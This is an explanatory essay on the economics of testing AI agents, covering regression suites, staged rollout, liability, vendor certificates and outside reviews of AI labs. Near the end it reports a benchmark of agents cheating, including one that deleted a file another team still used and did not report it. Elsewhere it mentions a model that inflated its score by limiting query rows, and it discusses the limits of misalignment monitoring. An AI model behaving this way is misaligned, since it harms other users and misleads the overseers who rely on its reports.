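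Rerunning every test after every edit wastes money, but a small edit can affect behaviour seemingly unrelated to what the engineer meant to change. Anthropic separates two kinds of tests for this reason. Capability tests contain tasks the agent still finds hard, and the team uses them to improve it. Regression tests contain tasks the agent already handles, so it should pass nearly all of them, and a fall in the score shows that something has broken. Once the agent reliably passes a capability test, the team can move that test to the regression suite.

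A sensible retest depends on what has changed:

- **The prompt.** Run the whole regression suite once, and run tasks related to the edited instruction several times.
- **A tool.** Run every task that uses the tool, include cases where it returns an error, and try a few forbidden actions to check that the limits still hold.
- **The agent's model.** Repeat everything, including adversarial tests and the full set of runs behind any reliability claim. Measure the reviewers' catch rate again too, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to see.
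- **The judge's model.** Have the new judge score stored runs that experts have already scored. There is no need to run the agent again.

Firms can easily forget to budget for the judge, the model that scores an agent's work. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reports that GitHub retired three models from the business plans of its coding assistant in November 2026. It warns that moving to a replacement can change how strictly a judge scores, so older results can no longer be compared with new ones. For example, an agent's score could fall by five points even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

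A firm comparing two versions should run both on the same tasks and look at the ones where the results differ. Suppose the old version passes 95 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 88. If the firm compares only the totals, luck would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. But if the versions differ on only nine tasks, and the new one fails eight of those, luck would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. The same runs then give stronger evidence that the new version is worse.

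Someone also has to read the transcripts of an agent's runs. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested a newer model on data analysis and found that it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. The gain began to look doubtful when Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned.

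Model upgrades cause problems often enough to justify this work. In the October 2026 survey that Marshall reports, 55% of respondents whose companies had swapped a model said the new one did at least as well as the old. The other 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped, or went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the software around the model probably affects results more than the choice among leading models, and Box now tests the model and software together.

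### Staged release and rollback

Releasing an update to a small share of customers first limits the damage if the update is bad, but it provides little evidence about ordinary failures. The furniture shop gets 274 requests a day, so 1% of its customers would send about 19 a week.

| Share of customers | Length of stage | Requests | Failure rate ruled out if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 week | 19 | Above 15% |
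| 10% | 2 weeks | 384 | Above 0.8% |
| 50% | 3 weeks | 2,877 | Above 0.1% |

The 1% stage is still worth having. If the update makes every run fail, the shop loses about $1,400 a day instead of $137,000. But going from 1% to everyone after a week without failures would be a mistake, since an agent that fails one run in 20 has about a 38% chance of completing 19 runs successfully.

Paying someone to check all 3,280 requests across the stages, at $3 each, costs about $9,800, compared with $65,500 for 3,000 test runs with expert scoring. However, any failures during the stages affect real customers, and the stages take six weeks, which leaves time for only eight releases a year. The shop should therefore test enough beforehand to rule out serious faults, and use the stages to confirm the lower failure rate.

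A rollback limits losses only if the firm can do it quickly. Aventurasoft, a software vendor, aims to return all traffic to the old version within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If every run is failing, each hour costs the shop about $5,700, so cutting a rollback from a day to half an hour saves about $134,000. The firm should decide in advance who can order a rollback and what result triggers it, for example two confirmed bad refunds in the first stage. Otherwise the team that built the new version will decide whether to withdraw it while hoping for a better next result.

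A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, and it works only until the supplier retires the old model. The shop should finish its staged rollout well before the retirement date and keep enough clerks available to process refunds by hand if both versions fail.

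## Why organisations test too little, and what changes that

Under-testing means spending less on verification than would minimise total expected cost. Some firms would have saved money themselves by testing longer, and they need better information about their own costs. Others under-test only if their customers' costs are included, because longer testing would have cost the firm money but saved its customers more. These firms need a reason to take their customers' losses into account.

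An organisation can test the right amount and still have failures reach customers. In the earlier example, the best release date left 11 faults in the program, and customers eventually ran into all of them.

### When customers bear the losses

In that example, the firm pays the full $10,000 for every fault left at release. Suppose it pays only a third, and its customers bear the rest in wrong payments and lost time. In the formula for the release date, c₂ falls from $10,000 to $3,333, and the expression in square brackets falls from 9 to 2.33. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is about 0.85, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 17 days. The firm now does best by releasing after 17 days instead of 44, with 43 faults left instead of 11.

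| Share of post-release costs the firm pays | Firm's best length of testing | Faults left | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 days | 11 | $420,000 |
| Two thirds | 35 days | 18 | $432,000 |
| Half | 28 days | 25 | $464,000 |
| A third | 17 days | 43 | $570,000 |
| A fifth | 0 days | 100 | $1,000,000 |

Releasing after 17 days saves the firm about $61,000 and costs its customers an extra $212,000. Better statistics wouldn't persuade this firm to test longer, because it has already chosen the release date that is cheapest for it. The table shows that a small gap between the firm's costs and everyone's does little harm. If the firm pays two thirds of the costs, the total rises by only 3%, but if it pays one fifth, the total more than doubles.

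A vendor's share of the cost of defects depends partly on who runs the software. *Patching the Cloud*, an economic model of release dates, starts from the observation that vendors of online services bear more of this cost than vendors whose customers run the software themselves. A vendor that hosts a refund agent pays for the extra support calls, but the shop still loses the $90 when the agent refunds an unbroken vase. Dissatisfied shops can change vendors, which gives the vendor some reason to test. A job applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects can't put the same pressure on the vendor, because the applicant isn't its customer.

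### Releasing early and repairing later

Software firms also release early because they can repair the product afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patches, which are corrections it sends to existing users. Writing a patch costs roughly the same however many people install it, so a $20,000 patch costs $20 per customer with 1,000 customers and two cents with a million. Expecting a large market therefore encourages the firm to release a buggier product and fix it later.

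The model's main result is that a firm with no competitors tests too much rather than too little. It releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that it can't charge customers for the full benefit of having the product sooner, so it has too little incentive to release early. In a market with two firms, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patches, so customers get better support.

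Early release is therefore efficient if customers gain a lot from the extra time, patches are cheap, and the faults do little harm before they are patched. Suppose an agent would save 2,000 customers $5 a day each. Releasing it 20 days earlier is worth $200,000 to them. If the shorter testing leaves 20 more faults that cost $2,000 each, the total is $40,000 and the firm should release early. At $15,000 each, the total is $300,000 and the firm should wait.

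Agents are easy to patch, since an engineer can correct a prompt once and every later run will use the corrected version. But neither a patch nor a rollback can undo what the agent has already done, so the case for early release is much stronger for an agent that drafts replies than for one that sends them.

Competition can also make firms hurry more than is good for everyone. If two vendors race for the same contract, most of the winner's gain is money the loser would have earned, and the customer gains only an earlier start. Evidence on the net effect is thin. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied security flaws that several vendors shared and found that competition affected how long vendors took to patch them. The study doesn't show whether the vendors had tested enough before release.

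### When building gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that unchecked AI work will grow because the cost of doing a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost of having an agent do task *i* is:

c_A(*i*) = *i*/K

Here *i* measures how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI. The cost of having a person verify the result is:

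c_H(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*)/S

In this formula, *w* is the wage, *t* is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. A firm uses an agent when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to check the result when c_H is below its verification budget for the task, *B*.

More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but it doesn't make the people who check the results more experienced. Suppose agents are cheaper than people for 40% of tasks, people can afford to check half of all tasks, and a task's difficulty is unrelated to how long its feedback takes. If computing power (K) doubles, the shares change as follows.

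| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent to do | 40% | 80% |
| Affordable to check | 50% | 50% |
| Cheaper for an agent and affordable to check | 20% | 40% |
| Cheaper for an agent but too expensive to check | 20% | 40% |

The amount of useful work that can be checked doubles, and so does the amount of work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to give agents the work they can't afford to check too, because the firms keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. They also expect checking to get harder over time, because agents are taking over the routine work that gives junior staff experience, and experienced checkers may become too expensive. For example, an expert who checks twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

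Several of the model's assumptions make the problem look harder than it may be for a firm. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it is routine enough for a program to do, so their conclusion that human time limits verification is partly true by definition. But a firm that pays for automatic tests still counts them as verification, and their cost falls as computing gets cheaper.

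The formula for c_H also includes the checker's wage for the whole time until the outcome is known. Catalini and colleagues include it because the checker remains responsible for the result while waiting. This makes sense for an investment that takes years to succeed or fail, but a clerk can check a refund in three minutes even if the customer might dispute it a month later. The firm carries a risk during that month, but it doesn't pay the clerk to wait.

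Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI systems checking other AI systems make many of the same mistakes, and they represent this with a large penalty in the model. The shared biases of AI judges, described earlier, support including a penalty, but nobody has produced an estimate of its size that a firm could use. The simplified model takes wages and verification budgets as given, although Catalini and colleagues note that liability and insurance could raise the budgets. The paper is theoretical and has no data on what firms spend.

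The refund firm's accounts show a smaller version of the problem. Each change to its agent costs about $3,550 to check: $552 for test runs and $3,000 for engineers to read the failures and correct the agent. Twenty changes a year cost $71,000. If AI coding tools let the team make sixty changes, checking them equally well would cost $213,000. If the budget stays at $71,000, each change gets a third as much checking as before, even though nobody has decided to cut testing.

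### Why managers undervalue testing

A manager can see what testing costs but not the failures it prevents. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, described the result in manufacturing. When managers pressed for more output, workers skipped maintenance and improvement work. Output rose at once and the breakdowns came later, so the pressure seemed to have worked. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found a similar pattern in American elections. They estimated that a dollar of disaster preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, yet voters rewarded presidents' parties for disaster relief but not for preparation.

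A firm can make prevented failures more visible by recording what each fault found in testing would probably have cost after release. These estimates are rough, and testers have a reason to exaggerate them, so someone outside the test team should check a few.

Testing also tends to come last, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. Suppose the refund firm plans eight weeks of building and four weeks of testing before a fixed release date. If building takes eleven weeks, a 38% overrun, testing shrinks by 75% to one week. Where developers test between other work, as they do at most of the young AI companies described earlier, the cut doesn't appear in the schedule.

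### Boeing and CrowdStrike

Two failures show the difference between testing too little and testing the wrong thing. Boeing did both with the 737 MAX, whose MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a programme under pressure to compete with Airbus on cost and schedule. Managers cut 2,000 hours of work on retesting the aircraft's electronics, 3,000 on supporting test flights and 8,000 on a flight simulator used by engineers.

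More hours of testing might not have revealed the danger, however. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS activated by mistake, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure also sets off several other alarms, so pilots in the simulator faced a simpler problem than the crews who crashed. Repeating the test would have produced the same reassuring results.

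According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had already paid for a test that revealed the danger, but it didn't use the result or pass it on to the aviation regulator.

Boeing also bore a large part of the cost. In January 2020, it estimated that the aircraft's grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Better verification would have benefited Boeing financially, so passing losses on to others can't fully explain its choices.

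The security company CrowdStrike is a clearer case of the wrong testing. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike traced the crash to a feature that required 21 inputs from software that supplied only 20. Earlier tests had passed because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch but missed it because of a separate fault.

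Installing the update on one ordinary Windows computer would have shown the crash within minutes, at almost no cost, while running the old tests a thousand more times would have found nothing. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of computers and watched for crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

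Both companies had large testing operations, so neither case supports a particular spending ratio. Both cases are also famous because they went badly, and nobody writes reports about the many firms that probably test just as narrowly without ever having a disaster.

### Testing time at AI laboratories

AI laboratories face strong pressure to release quickly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to check new models for safety. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, a later and more capable model. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

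A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the versions it released, that automation had made testing more efficient, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reply plausibly explains the shorter testing period. A thousand automated tests can run in parallel in a day, so less time needn't mean fewer tests. But automation doesn't speed up an expert who has to learn how a new model might help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't explain the reported cut in resources. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests, which involve retraining a model to bring out dangerous abilities, only on older models. The number of tests, the hours of expert work and the faults found would be better evidence than the number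 of days.

By the second half of 2026, laboratories were also citing safety as a reason to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In August, after a security incident during model testing, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

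Anthropic went further in November, when it postponed the start of a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its models and their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

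*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects. Even if they stayed for only six weeks, they would do more than 600 person-weeks of work, though some of it will go into making models safer rather than checking them.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimated effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused.

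Both views can be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead without much effect on when the technology arrives. If the estimate is roughly correct, it also weakens the argument that more time for safety work must hold back progress.

Repeated delays may achieve more than a single one. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model for research on better models. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, along with real controls built in the time gained.

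Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the company had been publicly traded for only eleven days, and the rise may have had other causes.

### When light testing is the right choice

Many agents do work that needs little testing. Suppose an agent sorts 50,000 customer messages a year into folders, and each misfiled message wastes $1 of staff time. If the agent misfiles 5% of messages, the mistakes cost $2,500 a year. A new batch of 20 test tasks, at $8,700, might help engineers halve the error rate. That would save $1,250 a year, so the tests would take seven years to pay for themselves, by which time the firm would have replaced the agent. Trying the agent out for a few hours would be enough.

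Delay also harms people outside the firm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, while also calling for a slower pace. The release-date formula can include these lost benefits. If each day of delay costs customers $5,000 on top of the firm's $5,000, the best length of testing for everyone combined is 30 days, the same as when the firm's own daily cost doubled.

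| What the firm pays | Firm's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All fault costs, its own cost of delay | 44 days | 30 days |
| A third of fault costs, its own cost of delay | 17 days | 30 days |

In the first row the firm tests too much, rather like the monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later*. In the second it tests too little. A real firm tests too little if it ignores more of its customers' losses from faults than of their losses from waiting. A firm selling a medical agent that would save lives every day might ignore large losses of both kinds.

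This argument is weakest for agents that can do irreversible or widespread harm. The message sorter's mistakes cost at most a few hundred dollars a day, so its owner can learn from them. An agent with access to a bank's payment system could lose more money in an hour than it would save in a year.

### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for more of the harm should make them test more. In the shared-loss example, raising the firm's share of the loss from a third to two thirds extends testing from 17 days to 35. Evidence from other industries suggests that liability changes behaviour, though not always for the better.

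In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared patients in the US military health system who could sue over their treatment with active-duty patients who couldn't. Hospitals spent about 5% less on those who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors apparently did extra work for patients who could sue, and it protected the doctors more than the patients. A firm that fears lawsuits over its agent might likewise pay for tests mainly because they would help its defence in court.

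Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied how product liability costs affected research spending by American manufacturers. Low and moderate costs were associated with more spending on product research, but very high costs were associated with less. Heavy liability could therefore keep some useful AI agents off the market as well as some dangerous ones.

Contracts can also shift the loss back to customers. The airline Delta said the CrowdStrike outage had cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of its claims proceed. Even without such a limit, a vendor can't pay more than it owns. If a startup with $1 million causes a $10 million loss, it bears at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to test than it would give a large company.

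A new European directive on product liability closes part of this gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and vendors can't exclude its protections by contract. But it protects private individuals against injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a shop whose agent overpays refunds. It is also too new to have measurably changed anyone's testing.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken these incentives. A firm with a $50,000 excess on a $1 million loss pays only 5% of it, so unconditional insurance gives the firm little reason to test. An insurer can restore the incentive by refusing cover, or charging more, unless the firm takes precautions the insurer specifies. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a report for the defence research institute RUSI, found that insurers had so far done less to improve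 security than many people had hoped.

After heavy losses from ransomware, many insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. This condition works because an insurer can easily check whether a firm meets it. An agent's failure rate is much harder to check, so insurers will probably have more success with conditions such as a cap on the agent's payments or a tested way to shut it down.

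### Independent testers and release rules

Separating testers from the people who want to release the product helps only if the testers are actually independent. Boeing had employees whose job was to represent the aviation regulator inside the company, but Boeing still decided their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that the House committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

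Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the inspectors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which a central fund paid the inspectors, the researchers chose which factory each one visited, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Inspectors under the new system reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and no one appears to have tried the same with AI agents. Still, it suggests that a test team shouldn't depend on the product manager for its budget or promotions.

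Release rules fix the required evidence before anyone is tempted to lower the standard. Experience with surgical checklists suggests that requiring a procedure may not improve results. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist for surgery in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, mostly because the government required hospitals to report using them, and found that deaths barely changed. The first study had no control group, so the checklist may never have been as effective as it seemed, but staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

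A firm should write testing rules that are hard to meet without doing the testing. A rule that the agent must complete 300 independent runs without a failure, and that someone outside the team must read 30 of them, is harder to fake than a rule that the team must test the agent.

If the refund firm had adopted such a rule, its three-week overrun in building would have delayed the release instead of eliminating three weeks of testing. Someone will eventually ask for an exception, and the person who decides should be accountable for the agent's losses as well as its deadline. That person should also record the reason for the decision, so that the firm can later compare the releases that followed the rule with those that didn't.

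## Judging whether a vendor has tested enough

A firm that buys an agent can't set the vendor's release rules and rarely sees the vendor's tests. It has to judge from the outside how careful the vendor was, and a vendor that tested very little will try to look as careful as other vendors.

### Why careful testing is hard to sell

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. The same could happen to well-tested agents. Suppose half the vendors of refund agents test carefully. Their agents are worth $60,000 a year to a shop and cost $50,000 a year to supply, including $30,000 for testing. The other half skip the testing, so their agents cost $20,000 a year to supply, but they make more mistakes and are worth $30,000.

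If shops can't tell the agents apart, they will pay at most the average value, $45,000. That doesn't cover a careful vendor's costs, so careful vendors have to stop testing or leave the market. Shops then buy untested agents at $30,000 or less, although they would have paid $55,000 for a tested one. In this example, careful vendors could survive only if they made up at least two thirds of the market, because the average value would then cover their costs.

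Reputation often solves this problem, since buyers of a bad product complain and warn others. It works less well for what Darby and Karni (1973) called credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. A refund agent is partly a credence good, because the shop hears about valid claims that the agent refuses but rarely about invalid ones that it pays. Customers would therefore give excellent reviews to an agent that paid every claim, and so perhaps would shops that never checked its decisions.

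Spence (1973) showed that a signal of quality separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more to send. A vendor's promise to repay the shop for each wrong refund is therefore a better signal than a web page about responsible AI, because the promise costs a careless vendor far more than a careful one, while the web page costs every vendor the same.

### What vendors publish

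Most vendors publish little about their testing. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents up to the end of 2025 for information about 30 widely used general-purpose agents.

| What the researchers could not find | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Any compliance standard, such as a security certificate | 5 |
| A safety framework | 10 |
| Information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
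| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |

Only three of the agents studied had documented outside testing: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Agents for business workflows had the largest gaps, with no public information for 66% of the safety questions, compared with 44% for chat agents.

These counts measure what vendors disclose, which is only loosely related to how much they test. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, and a vendor may share results privately with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A buyer should therefore ask for the results before drawing conclusions from their absence. It also shouldn't reject a vendor for admitting to a 2% failure rate and choose one that publishes nothing, because that gives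 vendors a reason to keep quiet.

Most published results are for the underlying model rather than the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with a safety document covering the agent itself. Besides the model, a refund agent has prompts, tools and access to a payment system, and any of these could cause a failure that tests of the model would miss.

A vendor can't test exactly what a buyer will use if the buyer builds part of it. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets business customers build their own agents from templates. HubSpot names a firm that tried to break into its system, but the researchers found no account of the method or the results. Even a full account wouldn't show whether a shop using Breeze had written its own refund rules correctly.

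### The same model in different products

Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. For the AlphaEval benchmark, Lu and colleagues ran the same models inside several commercial agent products. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Product | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | Not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
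| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code. A vendor that quotes its model's best published score may therefore be selling a product that does much worse.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test only for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The three overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, which gives their average a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, too wide to separate Claude Code from Cursor. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored many of the answers, so the scoring may be biased towards its own answers over GPT-5.2's. But such a bias is unlikely to explain why the scores Claude Opus 4.6's answers received varied so much between products.

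Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. In Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 overall but scored 46 on finance tasks, where GPT-5.2 scored 63. No combination of model and product scored above 39 at choosing job applicants to interview, although the highest score on procurement was 88. Newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but a buyer should still ask for results from the product it would use, on work like its own.

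### Certificates

Certificates are much more common than published test results, and vendors often display them as evidence of quality. Most show that the vendor follows certain procedures.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect customers' data, such as who can log in | Whether the agent makes the right decisions |
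| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility | How often any particular agent fails |
| AIUC-1 | Company procedures and technical tests of the agent, including attacks on it | How often the agent fails on the buyer's own requests |

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months, so it is better evidence. Security is the only compulsory subject. A vendor can add "processing integrity", which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but this doesn't give a failure rate for an AI model's judgement.

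ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certified vendor should have a process for deciding how much to test, and an auditor can check that it follows the process. The standard doesn't set a minimum success rate, and a vendor could document that it tests each release with 20 tasks, run those tasks every time and keep its certificate.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what a buyer of agents needs, because it requires repeated tests of the agent itself. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. It has a reason to be strict if it loses money when certified agents fail, but a reason to pass more vendors if it earns mainly from certification. A buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate and check that it covers the agent, model and tools the vendor is offering.

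A shop that gives an agent its customers' addresses needs evidence about data security, and a SOC 2 report is useful for that. But the shop shouldn't also treat the report as evidence that the agent pays the right refunds.

### Public comparisons of models

Buyers can also use tests that third parties run the same way on many models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

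One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A refund agent told to clear its queue might likewise approve every claim.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
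|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Three of these models belong to Google's Gemini family, and their rates range from 8% to 63%, so if a vendor says its agent "runs on Gemini", the buyer should ask for the exact model.

The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% shouldn't influence a purchase. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model would score 0.3 points worse if it cheated 7.5 percentage points more often in one scenario. The gap between 1% and 63% is too large to explain this way.

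Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that a model that cheats on minor tasks may also cheat on more important ones. That is plausible, but these rates don't show how often a model would cheat when handling refunds, because Gray Swan tests models in its own scenarios and a vendor's product may add safeguards or new opportunities to cheat. A shop can use the tracker to narrow down its choices, but should concentrate on the benchmarks relevant to the agent's work. For an agent that reads customers' receipts, resisting hidden instructions matters more than refusing questions about chemical weapons.

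A reported cheating rate also depends on how well cheating is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to search the full record of each test run for rule violations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some violations. A vendor that keeps only final scores could have counted cheating runs as successes, so a buyer should ask to read some complete records.

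### What privileged access settles

An outside reviewer can sometimes see evidence that a vendor won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, with different levels of access.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of its safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

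The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own account, so their access could not reveal weaknesses that Anthropic had overlooked.

METR had much wider access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers couldn't check much of METR's reasoning.

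In a third arrangement, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to make a preliminary assessment before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own over ten working days | Could review and edit it |
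| October, misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November, automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact it, but METR could disclose whether the redactions mattered |

A vendor could describe all three as independent evaluation. When a vendor of refund agents makes the same claim, the buyer should ask what the reviewer saw, whether the reviewer ran any tests, and who could change the text. A review can still be useful if the vendor had a right to edit it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but published their criticism and kept their conclusions. A reviewer can also influence the vendor. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version.

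*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the more basic objection that companies don't yet make standard safety claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a certain hidden fault. Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether that is true.

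The objection is much weaker for a refund agent, because a vendor can claim that its agent fails in fewer than 1% of refunds under $200, and a tester can check that. If a vendor offers an outside review of a vague claim, the buyer should ask for a claim with a number in it.

### Who pays the auditor

Even a clear claim needs an auditor willing to report that it is false. In the Gujarat experiment described earlier, auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Other inspectors repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. Random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and repeat checks reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

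Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, in which the factory was no longer their customer. Hiring a more respected firm might therefore not have helped much.

AI companies are now setting up arrangements that share some features of the old system. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from the consulting firm would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding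 its own independent evaluator* (2026).

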